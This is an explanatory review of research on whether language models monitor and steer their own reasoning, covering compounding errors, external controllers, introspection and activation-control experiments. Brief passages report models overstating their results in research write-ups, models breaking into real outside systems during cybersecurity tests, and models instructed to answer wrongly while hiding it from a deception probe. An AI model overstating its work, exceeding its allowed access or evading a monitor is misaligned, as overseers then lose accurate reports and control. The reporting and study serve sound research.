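A long task leaves room for many mistakes, however good the plan. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that language models are bound to go astray because their errors compound. He explained why in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Each new token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is $e$ at every step and nothing brings the text back, the chance of a flawless chain of $n$ steps is

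$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is about 0.00004. LeCun prefers a system that works on an internal representation of the whole answer, scores how well it fits the question, and turns it into words only at the end. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still considered language models essentially a dead end.

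### What repair does to the arithmetic

The formula assumes that nobody ever repairs an error. Suppose that a controller catches and repairs a share $c$ of the errors as they happen. If it catches 95 per cent, the chance of ending without an unrepaired error is

$$(1 - e(1-c))^n = (1 - 0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.61.$$

The controller also has to leave good steps alone. If it spoils one good step in a thousand, the chance falls from 0.61 to about 0.23.

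Catching errors as they happen only slows the decline, and over 10,000 steps the chance of success is below 1 per cent again. Finding them later can stop the decline altogether. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model in which a system is either on or off track and has some chance of recovering at every step. If that chance is $r$, the probability of being on track after $n$ steps is

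$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n.$$

The last term shrinks towards zero, so the probability settles at $r/(e+r)$ however long the task is.

| What happens to errors (1 per cent of steps) | Chance of ending on track after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing repairs them | 0.00004 | Effectively zero |
| A controller repairs 95 per cent at once | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Each later step has a 10 per cent chance of recovery | 0.91 | 0.91 |

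LeCun's argument depends on whether models can recover from their errors. Miranda regards this as an empirical question, and expects the answer to depend on whether the system includes a verifier, such as a program that checks proofs. Recovery also requires that the error can be undone, which is true of a bad paragraph in a draft but not of too much salt in a soup.

LeCun himself calls it "a very strong assumption" that errors at different tokens are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that a transformer can use everything it has written so far, which makes independence unlikely. It adds that the most common answer from several attempts is often more accurate than a single attempt. If errors accumulated uniformly, more attempts would only produce more failures.

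A more recent version of the argument, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), compares the model's text with a reference text, using a measure of distance that can't shrink as the texts get longer, so by definition later tokens can't undo an error. This measure suits a telephone number, where one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong, but not a proof, because a writer who makes a mistake, says so and starts again may end up with a valid proof that looks nothing like the reference.

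In the online discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, one critic argued that LeCun is refuted because a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so its chance of being wrong can go down as well as up. A defender replied that small differences between a model and the writers it learned from still add up. If the model's text is on average 1 per cent less likely per token than theirs, it is more than 20,000 times less likely after 1,000 tokens, and by then, the defender argued, the model is working with text unlike anything in its training. Another participant answered that an unlikely text can still make sense, as a person's diary does even though nobody has written it before.

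The defender also predicted that models would recover easily from slips of grammar, because the internet is full of slips followed by correct text. They would recover less well from errors in the kind of thinking people do in private, because few examples of those corrections are written down. If so, a model trained only on finished shopping lists would learn little about what to do when the shop is closed.

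### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether error rates stay constant over a long task. They gave models a list that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" was 12 and "chair" was −5, the total after both would be 7. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

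All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. Even when all the earlier totals were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The more wrong totals they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Larger models had the same problem.

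Sinha and colleagues suspect that this comes from training models to predict likely text. A page full of wrong sums was probably written by someone who is bad at sums, so another wrong sum is a likely continuation. But someone who wants the right total has reason to take more care after seeing those mistakes. The experiment therefore distinguishes predicting text from pursuing a goal, and these models behaved more like predictors.

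Earlier mistakes didn't make reasoning models less accurate, and these models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, because it rewards correct answers over likely ones.

However, the measure of per-turn accuracy gave credit for correctly updating the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that added 12 to a mistaken total of 40 and got 52 would receive full credit for that turn. So the result shows that earlier mistakes stopped leading to new ones, but not that the models corrected the earlier mistakes.

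### Signs of being on the right track

A model has to detect a mistake before it can correct it without help. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of this detection in a very small model (3 million parameters) that they trained from scratch. Their task, ChainSearch, is a version of Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used, and it lets the model write a marker to return to an earlier position. In one training example, the target is 425 and the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The search tries 6 × 75, goes back, then finds 10 × 50 − 75.

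This game is useful because a program can work out whether each position is a dead end. If only 450 and 3 were left, for example, no operation on them would give 425, so the model would have to go back. The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether the current position could still lead to the target, and whether the final answer would be right.

The probes did better than chance from early in the search. By the end, they correctly distinguished a successful attempt from a failed one about 94 per cent of the time. Some of this late accuracy was probably easy to achieve, because by then the text often shows whether the search has reached the target. The early accuracy is better evidence that the model's activations track its progress.

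Nwadike and colleagues then edited the activations to make them more like those of a successful search. They constructed the edit in several ways, including optimising it directly to make correct answers more likely, but none helped consistently. In tests on 256 problems, the best edits corrected five wrong answers but spoiled three or four right ones. One edit, applied to all the model's attention heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. Repeating the edits throughout the search changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

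The experiment shows that researchers can read information from a model that they can't easily use to improve its reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't monitor its search, because a model could use a monitoring signal even if changing that signal didn't improve its reasoning. If the signal works as a monitor, moving it towards "dead end" should make the model go back more often, even from good positions. The edits did change how often the model went back, but they didn't consistently improve its reasoning.

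Nwadike and colleagues report that other researchers have changed how often larger models backtrack by editing their activations, and that some have raised accuracy by reducing excessive reflection. Models therefore have internal states that affect backtracking, and internal states that track whether the reasoning is going well. To show that a model steers itself, researchers would have to connect the two, for example by showing that a model no longer leaves a dead end when its internal signal of the dead end is blocked.

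### Asking a model to monitor itself

A simpler approach is to tell the model to check its work. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) wrote prompts that told a model to plan its approach, monitor each step and evaluate the result, based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. They compared these prompts with others on two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama-3, which doesn't normally reason at length before answering, and Qwen3, which does.

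Volunteers read pairs of Qwen3's answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, and recorded what happened whenever the model made a mistake.

| After a mistake, the model | With the monitoring prompts (24 mistakes) | With the other prompts (43 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly acknowledged a possible error | 15 | 22 |
| Correctly identified the error | 14 | 12 |
| Tried to fix it | 13 | 20 |
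| Improved the answer | 12 | 7 |

The model acknowledged a possible error more than half the time with either kind of prompt. The larger difference was in how often it identified what was wrong. With the other prompts, it tried to fix 20 mistakes but had correctly identified only 12, so at least some of its repairs were guesses.

The samples are small, though. Ordinary step-by-step prompting led to repairs in 3 of 12 cases, and the difference between that and 12 of 24 could easily be due to chance. Also, the volunteers judged monitoring from what the model wrote, and the prompts had told the model to write as if it were monitoring.

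The monitoring prompts often hurt Llama-3's performance. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 80.7 per cent with a plain prompt to 69.6 per cent with the monitoring prompts. On a test of finding and correcting errors, the monitoring prompts raised its score from 52.9 to 68.1 per cent, but asking it to reason step by step raised it to 75.0. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the monitoring prompts distracted the model from the problem. Checking uses some of a thinker's capacity, so it can introduce more errors than it removes.

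The researchers also had each model decide which questions needed careful monitoring. Llama-3's score on the error-correction test then fell from 68.1 to 57.3 per cent, apparently because it often classified short but tricky questions as easy. Anyone who monitors their thinking only on problems that look hard will miss mistakes on those that look easy, as people do with the bat-and-ball problem.

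### Controllers added from outside

Sometimes a model notices a flaw in a question and carries on anyway. Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SOMA* a mathematics question that couldn't be answered because part of a fraction was missing. Qwen3-8B wrote almost immediately that something was missing. It then continued for more than 6,000 tokens, made an assumption about the missing part and gave an answer.

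SOMA adds an outside controller that reads what the model writes. About every 256 tokens, a separate, faster model estimates the probability $p$ that a particular failure is occurring, such as continuing to look for a definite answer after finding that information is missing. The controller keeps a running score of the evidence,

$$S \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; S + \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right\}.$$

A probability of 0.8 adds about 1.4 to the score, 0.5 adds nothing, and 0.3 subtracts about 0.8. When the score first rises above zero, the controller inserts a reminder into the model's reasoning and starts counting again. If the score then reaches a threshold, the controller ends the reasoning and has the model decline to answer. The threshold for Qwen3-8B was 4, so three readings of 0.8 after the reminder would be enough.

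Across two sets of questions, this raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-8B declined to answer from 70.5 to 87.2 per cent. It also raised the share of answerable questions that the model declined from 2.4 to 8.0 per cent. The researchers separated the effects of the reminder and the takeover on a smaller set of questions.

| Version | Qwen3-8B: declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions | DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model: declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions |
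|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 72% | 3% | 36% | 3% |
| Reminders only | 74% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| Reminders and takeover | 92% | 10% | 60% | 4% |

The reminder, which asked the model to check again whether it had everything it needed, made almost no difference. Most of the gain came from taking the decision away from the model. Qian and colleagues also tested a method in which a probe detected unanswerable questions from the model's activations and prompted the model to decline. This did about as well on Qwen3-8B, raising the share to 86.5 per cent. So the model seems to have had information that it didn't act on, much like Duncan's participants, who could state a rule that they weren't following.

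SOMA also addresses the opposite problem, in which a model keeps checking an answer it has already confirmed. The controller shortened Qwen3-8B's output by 36 per cent with no loss of average accuracy. In one case it cut the output from 21,665 tokens to 1,120. Reminders worked better here, and even without any takeovers they shortened output by 16 per cent on the smaller set of questions.

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, regard such overthinking as a failure of control and hold that a model should continue only while more reasoning is worth the extra computation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model as a controller for a separate reasoning model, which they left unchanged. At the end of a paragraph of reasoning, the controller can let the reasoning continue, have it shortened, skip ahead or stop it. The controller's reward in training depended on whether the final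 answer was right, with a bonus for shorter correct solutions.

With this controller, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote 47 per cent less, and its average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 53.3 to 59.0 per cent. The controller also improved models it hadn't been trained with, although the accuracy of one larger model stayed about the same.

More capable models weren't necessarily better controllers. The DeepSeek model solved 85.2 per cent of a standard mathematics set by itself, 88.0 per cent with the trained controller and 76.4 per cent with GPT-5.6-Luna as the controller. GPT-5.6-Luna too often cut short the reasoning on difficult problems. The small controller had the same fault before training. On the hardest problems, it shortened the reasoning 87 per cent of the time and let it continue less than 1 per cent of the time. After training, it let the reasoning continue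 77 per cent of the time.

### What the need for an outside controller shows

SOMA and MetaCtrl support the idea that goal-directed thinking needs control as well as plausible next steps. The reasoning models often had what they needed to solve the problem or decline it, but they did better when something else controlled how they proceeded.

But neither system is evidence that the controller must be something other than a language model. MetaCtrl's controller is a language model that reads text and writes a short instruction, and it became good at this through reinforcement learning. If one language model can learn to control another, there is no obvious reason a single model couldn't learn both jobs. Separating the jobs does have practical advantages, such as using the same controller with several reasoning models.

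The failures may also reflect what training rewarded. Developers often reward a right answer without penalizing extra length, in which case a model loses no reward by checking an answer ten times. And if every training question has an answer, training never rewards a model for declining to give one. A student who has only taken exams with solvable questions might also invent a missing number. Most of the models in these experiments were also small, so the results don't show how often the strongest current models need this kind of help.

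### Whether "wait" reflects any checking

Arguments that models monitor themselves rest largely on what the models write. Reasoning models produce phrases such as "wait" and "aha", and DeepSeek presented an "aha moment" as a striking result of training its R1 model. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, object that these words may not serve the same purpose for models as they do for people. When a person says "aha", something has just changed in their mind. They argue that a language model has no such internal state, and that writing "aha" only adds a token to its context.

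That argument is insufficient because one token can make a large difference, as "Okay" did at the start of Olmo's answers. A model also doesn't need a hidden memory to monitor its work, because it can compute a mismatch from the text each time it produces a token. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so.

Their best evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned only from mazes and their solutions. Others also learned to write out the steps of A\*, a standard search procedure, before giving the path. For a third group, the researchers swapped the steps between mazes, so each maze came with a search through a different one.

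| What the model learned to write before the path | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid written search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | – |
| The search through the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| The search through a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

Models that wrote steps from the wrong maze did slightly better than models trained on real searches, even though those steps can't be used to check anything about the right maze. So an improvement from writing before answering isn't evidence that the writing contains useful reasoning. The extra tokens may just let the model do more computation, as the meaningless dots did in the experiments Buckner cites.

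Reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the written searches more valid. In one group of models trained on real searches, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct solutions with a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. In another group, both figures rose. The reward depended only on the path, not on whether the written steps were right.

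LeCun objects that language models spend the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. A model could make up for this by writing more when a problem is harder. One model did this on the kind of maze it had trained on, where the rank correlation between the length of its writing and the length of the real search was 0.98. On an unfamiliar kind of maze, the correlation was 0.02.

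These results don't show that the words large reasoning models write are meaningless. Valmeekam and colleagues taught some models to write irrelevant steps, so it isn't surprising that those models did. When they taught models real searches and tested them on familiar mazes before any reinforcement learning, 81 to 98 per cent of the correct solutions came with a valid search, even though a single wrong step made a search invalid. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that passages in a chain of thought may sometimes correspond to reasoning, but deny that users can rely on this. In one of their studies, showing people a model's reasoning made them more likely to accept its answers, including wrong ones.

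Some evidence suggests that the timing of words like "Wait" matters. Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into a base model's solutions according to a fixed rule, and the solutions got worse. The trained model used the word often and did better, so it was apparently responding to something about the particular solution. Gandhi and colleagues' results are mixed, since Llama benefited from examples of checking that ended in wrong answers but not from filler.

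The missing-fraction question shows the reverse problem, that a model can write about checking without this controlling what it does. Qwen3-8B's remark that something was missing was true and relevant, but had little effect on what it did. A direct test would put an error into one copy of a chain of thought and a harmless change of similar size into another, then compare what follows. If "wait" reflects checking, it should appear more often after the error than after the harmless change, and a repair should follow it.

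### Tasks that take a person hours

Despite these failures, models can now complete very long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 27-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

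This is hard to reconcile with the simple version of LeCun's argument. If 1 per cent of tokens contained a fatal error, half of all attempts would fail within about 70 tokens. Suppose a 27-hour task involves one important decision a minute, or 1,620 in all. To succeed half the time, a model can leave a fatal error uncorrected in only about one decision in 2,300. A model that achieves this must either make very few fatal errors or correct most of them.

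METR's result doesn't show whether models can discover their own errors or only respond to errors they are shown. The tasks mostly involve software, where running a program often reveals that something is wrong. A failed test puts the mismatch into the model's context, so the model has to respond to the error but doesn't have to discover it. The model still has to steer back toward the goal, but this takes less self-monitoring than a mathematician needs to find a gap in their own proof.

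A long task also gives a model many chances to drift from its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave models a goal at the start and then exposed them to competing objectives as they worked. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context as it got longer. Sinha and colleagues' models similarly followed wrong totals with more wrong totals.

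A model can make too little effort to reach a goal without drifting from it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measured how well models could do the separate parts of a task, and used this to predict how well they should do the whole. Most models fell short of the prediction, so they weren't making full use of their abilities. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only moderately. Both studies tested models that are now old, and METR's newer results suggest that persistence has improved a great deal.

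### Persisting when the goal no longer makes sense

Suppose the twelve dinner guests cancel at five o'clock, but the cook still goes out to buy the rice and finds another shop when the first is shut. The cook is keeping to the goal and correcting mistakes along the way, and each step makes sense as a way to feed twelve people. But the cook has failed to register that there is no longer any reason to feed them.

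A controller therefore has to compare each step with the goal, and also compare the goal's assumptions with what the thinker has since learned. The fire commander in Klein's example made the second comparison when he switched from fighting the fire to evacuating the building. Qwen3-8B failed to make it when the fraction was missing, and kept trying to produce an answer after finding that the question didn't have one.

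The same weakness can appear at the end of a long project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

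The models kept working towards the goal but didn't report their progress accurately. They may not have noticed the shortfall, or may have noticed it and left it out. Learning to write like research papers, which usually report success, could also have contributed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test whether the models could assess the same results accurately when someone else presented them.

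More serious cases occurred during cybersecurity tests in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

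In the incidents Anthropic describes, the models failed to reconsider their task when evidence contradicted the assumption that made it acceptable. This is hard to explain as drift or as a simple failure to correct mistakes, since the models kept to the task they had been given and their steps served it. The people running the tests supplied the false assumption, which explains why the models started with it but not why they held on to it.

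Better persistence could make this problem worse. A model that ignores distractions is less likely to drift, but it may also ignore evidence that the task has become pointless or harmful. It should judge new evidence by what it means for the goal, not by how closely it relates to the current step. Training that rewards only finished tasks doesn't teach a model to do this. The training would also need to include tasks in which the right response to new evidence is to stop.

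## Whether models can monitor and direct their internal states

A model can describe its own reasoning accurately on one problem and falsely on another. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) describes two problems that Anthropic researchers gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down, the model answered correctly, and the steps it reported matched its internal computation. It also added 36 and 59 correctly, partly through a mechanism that responds to sums near 92, but the steps it reported were not the ones it had used.

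Readers can't tell from the two explanations alone which one is false. Similarly, a chain of thought can describe a check that the model's computation never included. Researchers have to measure or edit a model's activations to find out what it registers about itself.

### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback experiments with people, someone who fears spiders might look at pictures of them while a screen shows a fear score based on their brain activity. They try to bring the score down by any mental strategy they like. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, using sentences in which someone describes doing something moral or immoral. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence to get $h$, measured how far $h$ lay along a chosen direction $w$, and turned the result into a label:

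$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot h > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model saw up to 256 sentences with their labels and had to infer what the labels tracked. In the reporting task, it predicted the label of a new sentence. In explicit control, it wrote a sentence to match a given label. In implicit control, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could match the label only by processing the same words differently.

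The models did best when $w$ was the direction that most clearly separated moral from immoral sentences. The other directions were principal components, which are ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Models could report and control the first few fairly well, but had little control over low-ranking ones such as the 512th. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

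The measure of control was the difference between the average activations when the model aimed for label 1 and for label 0, divided by their typical spread. If the averages were 3 and 1 and the spread was 1, the effect would be 2. Implicit control produced much smaller effects than explicit control. Much of the apparent control therefore came from choosing suitable words. Control was also imprecise. Asking for one of the high-ranking components was usually less effective at shifting it than asking for a different component.

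Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the reporting task doesn't require a model to examine its activations. If sentences about kindness are labelled 1 and sentences about theft are labelled 0, the model can classify a new sentence by its meaning. Lindsey favours a definition that requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same effort. This definition could be applied here by giving one model's labels to another model. If the second model predicted them equally well, the first would have shown no special access to itself.

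### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey's main experiment removes this shortcut by inserting a concept into the model's activations that isn't in the text. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert a thought into its activations, inserted the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an inserted thought before mentioning the word and identified the thought correctly.

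Lindsey tested nine Claude models. The best, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials, and only at the best layer and insertion strength. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an insertion, though the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The insertion didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result.

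In one failed trial, after "ocean" was inserted, the model wrote that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected what it wrote without affecting its report. At high insertion strengths, the concept dominated the output. With "vegetables" inserted, a model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

A model's ability to name a concept already in its activations isn't surprising, but its ability to detect that something is out of place needs explaining. Lindsey suggests a mechanism that detects unusual activity, and some results fit this. Patterns with no known meaning still led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, though they had to be much stronger than concept patterns, and the words it produced seemed arbitrary.

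*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a replication by Lederman and Mahowald in models that anyone can download. The models could often tell that something was wrong but made up what it was. Lederman and Mahowald also investigated a less introspective explanation. Inserting "bread" may make an ordinary question about inserted thoughts unlikely as text, and the model may be reacting to that unlikelihood. It would then be detecting unlikely text, as any good predictor can, rather than a fact about its own state.

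*Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs that Qwen-32B and two other models can detect edits to their activations. The researchers made the edits only while the model processed the first turn, so they were no longer active when it answered. In all three models the signal was weaker in the final layers, which may be why answers often don't reflect it. Training can strengthen the ability. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained models to detect inserted concepts with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and no false alarms, and the models identified 71.2 per cent of concepts absent from training.

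Prediction alone doesn't seem to produce this ability. The base models that Lindsey tested often reported insertions when there were none, and no model reported them more often when there was one. But these models may just not have learned to answer such questions, since some older Claude models did better after training that made them less likely to refuse.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey also tested whether models can change their internal states on request. The model was told to copy an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. In every Claude model, the internal pattern for "aquariums" was stronger when the model was told to think about them than when it was told not to. In most, the pattern was stronger than normal even when the model was told not to think about them. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as telling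 the model to. In recent models, the pattern had faded by the final layer, so it did not affect the copied sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues found that models' silent thought could include calculation. Their method finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes a model more likely to say that word later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the pattern for "nine" appeared at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. Models also had difficulty ignoring a topic when told to, as people do when told not to think of a white bear. The topic's pattern was less active than when models were told to concentrate on it, but more active than when it was never mentioned.

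These patterns affect the model's answers. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 activated the pattern for "spider" and answered 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Similar replacements on 50 questions produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

The patterns make up only a small part of a model's activity, which agrees with Ji-An and colleagues' conclusion. They accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a typical concept's representation. In a test where the model thought of an item and then named it, swapping in this part of another item's representation put that item among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials. Swapping in the rest did so on only 5 per cent.

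The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, also cautions that the patterns are at best a useful approximation of the space in which the model thinks. Dehaene and Naccache (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026) nevertheless see several close similarities to the human brain's global workspace, the shared channel that in their theory makes information available for report and reasoning.

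### Whether anything is being controlled

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeated the aquarium test on 14 open models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and found that all of them could hold a word in mind. Larger models showed no clear advantage, so the researchers suspect a simple mechanism in which the instruction marks a word as worth attending to and attention carries it forward to later tokens. They think metacognition is an unlikely explanation in the smallest models.

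*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* turned the test into a benchmark with six measures and applied it to 25 open models.

| What the benchmark measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Thinking about a word on request | Nearly all models could, often strongly |
| Pushing a word below its normal level | Almost none could |
| Thinking at a set intensity from 1 to 4 | Most put the intensities in the right order |
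| Thinking only at the start, middle or end of the sentence | Varied widely |
| Keeping the word active across every type of token | Varied widely |
| Thinking only at a particular layer | None could |

The models scored between 0.059 and 0.538 on a combined scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect control. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models, scored highest, and in five of seven model families the newest model scored lowest. The Olmo models' scores rose from 0.09–0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 by the end, then changed little during post-training. So unlike the detection of inserted thoughts, this ability seems to come mostly from learning to predict text.

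A commenter on the benchmark questioned whether it measures control at all. A model told to think about bread at intensity 4 has to represent its task, perhaps as something like "extra topic: bread; strength: 4", and the benchmark may just be detecting that representation. A model told not to think about bread may represent bread as something to avoid, in a form the benchmark doesn't detect. The different instructions would then produce different representations without the model controlling anything. One reply was that it is hard to see how this differs from control, because a model that reliably enters the state it is told to enter has the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

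The same objection could apply to people. After Ach's participants resolved to add, the digits 6 and 2 brought 8 to mind, often with nothing in between. Their resolution also produced a different state, which produced a different answer. If that isn't control, neither is much of what people do on purpose. But this comparison doesn't show that models have a controller in the sense that matters here, because Ach's determining tendencies kept a task active without checking the result, and the benchmark gives no evidence that models do more.

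A heater on a timer and a heater with a thermostat can keep a room equally warm on an ordinary day, but if someone opens a window, only the thermostat makes the heater run longer. Researchers could run a similar test on a model that is thinking about bread at intensity 4, by subtracting 2 from the pattern at every token. If the instruction merely sets the level, the measured intensity should stay at about 2. If the model compares the level with the instruction, it should compensate and bring the intensity back towards 4. Without such a test, the results support Ach's kind of influence better than they support steering.

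One experiment suggests that models have limited influence over their internal states. In the study of 14 open models, researchers told Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to deliberately answer certain questions wrongly and hide it. They also told the models that a probe was reading their activations for deception, and asked them to keep its score low. The models kept giving wrong answers, but the probe's score didn't fall. Although the models could add an unrelated word to their activations while copying a sentence, they apparently couldn't remove a state that their task involved.

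### Confidence

Confidence is more natural for a thinker to monitor than an inserted word, and easier to score, because researchers can compare it with whether the answer was right. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, distinguishes calibration from metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how well a thinker's confidence matches how often it is right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

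Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Chance that a right answer has the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 82% | 100% |

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to check. Model B is overconfident, but rechecking the four answers it was least confident in would find every mistake. A controller needs confidence that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, as Model B's is.

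Sensitivity also tends to be higher on easy tasks, so psychologists often divide it by a measure of how well the thinker does the task. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it has been lost. Liu and colleagues report ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 when researchers read confidence from small models' token probabilities, but 0.62 to 0.92 when models stated their confidence in words. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and tasks, but it suggests that models have information about their own reliability that they don't express. The rating scale may be part of the problem. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three-quarters of the ratings fell on three numbers, and a scale from 0 to 20 worked better.

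Overall, the survey describes models' sensitivity as weak to moderate. Some models did better than people at particular tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, but those experiments were small. Cash and colleagues, who ran some of them, also found that models were mostly overconfident across several tasks and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done. In debates, models' confidence rose as the argument went on, and both sides could be confident of winning.

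Better reasoning doesn't reliably bring better self-monitoring. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict their own success better than chance, but that reasoning models were no better at this than other models. Sha and colleagues found that long chains of thought improved answers but made it harder for models to judge them, and that in some families the smallest reasoning model judged its answers with the highest sensitivity. Their tasks all involved manipulating digits, so the result may not hold for other tasks. Reasoning and self-monitoring may still be able to improve together. Liu and colleagues describe training that rewards models for judging their own accuracy well, which made their stated confidence better reflect their internal uncertainty.

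A model can also fail to use information in its activations. Li and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, found that reasoning models' activations contained information about how difficult a problem was or whether they would succeed, but that the models often didn't change their approach in response. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these models had some monitoring but little control. Other researchers used a probe to read such information from a model and determine when it should use a tool. This improved the decisions, but the control came from the probe rather than the model.

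### From registering to acting

In the aquarium test, a goal persists across a whole sentence, as the first of the four tests for a controller requires. But the word "aquariums" doesn't guide the copying, just as the thought of twelve guests doesn't guide someone washing the car. The spider experiment is better evidence that a silent thought can guide later steps, though only the few needed to answer one question.

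Another of Lindsey's experiments provides the best evidence that models detect mismatches in their own behaviour. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but supplied an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey inserted "bread" into the activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Inserting a different word, or inserting "bread" after the answer, didn't have this effect. So the model was comparing what it had apparently said with a record of what it had been about to say.

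However, this compares the output with an intention, not with a goal. Someone who means to write that the ball costs 25 cents, and does so, has made no slip, but the answer is still wrong. A check of this kind would catch words that someone else had put into the model's output, but not the model's own reasoning mistakes, because those are usually what it was about to output.

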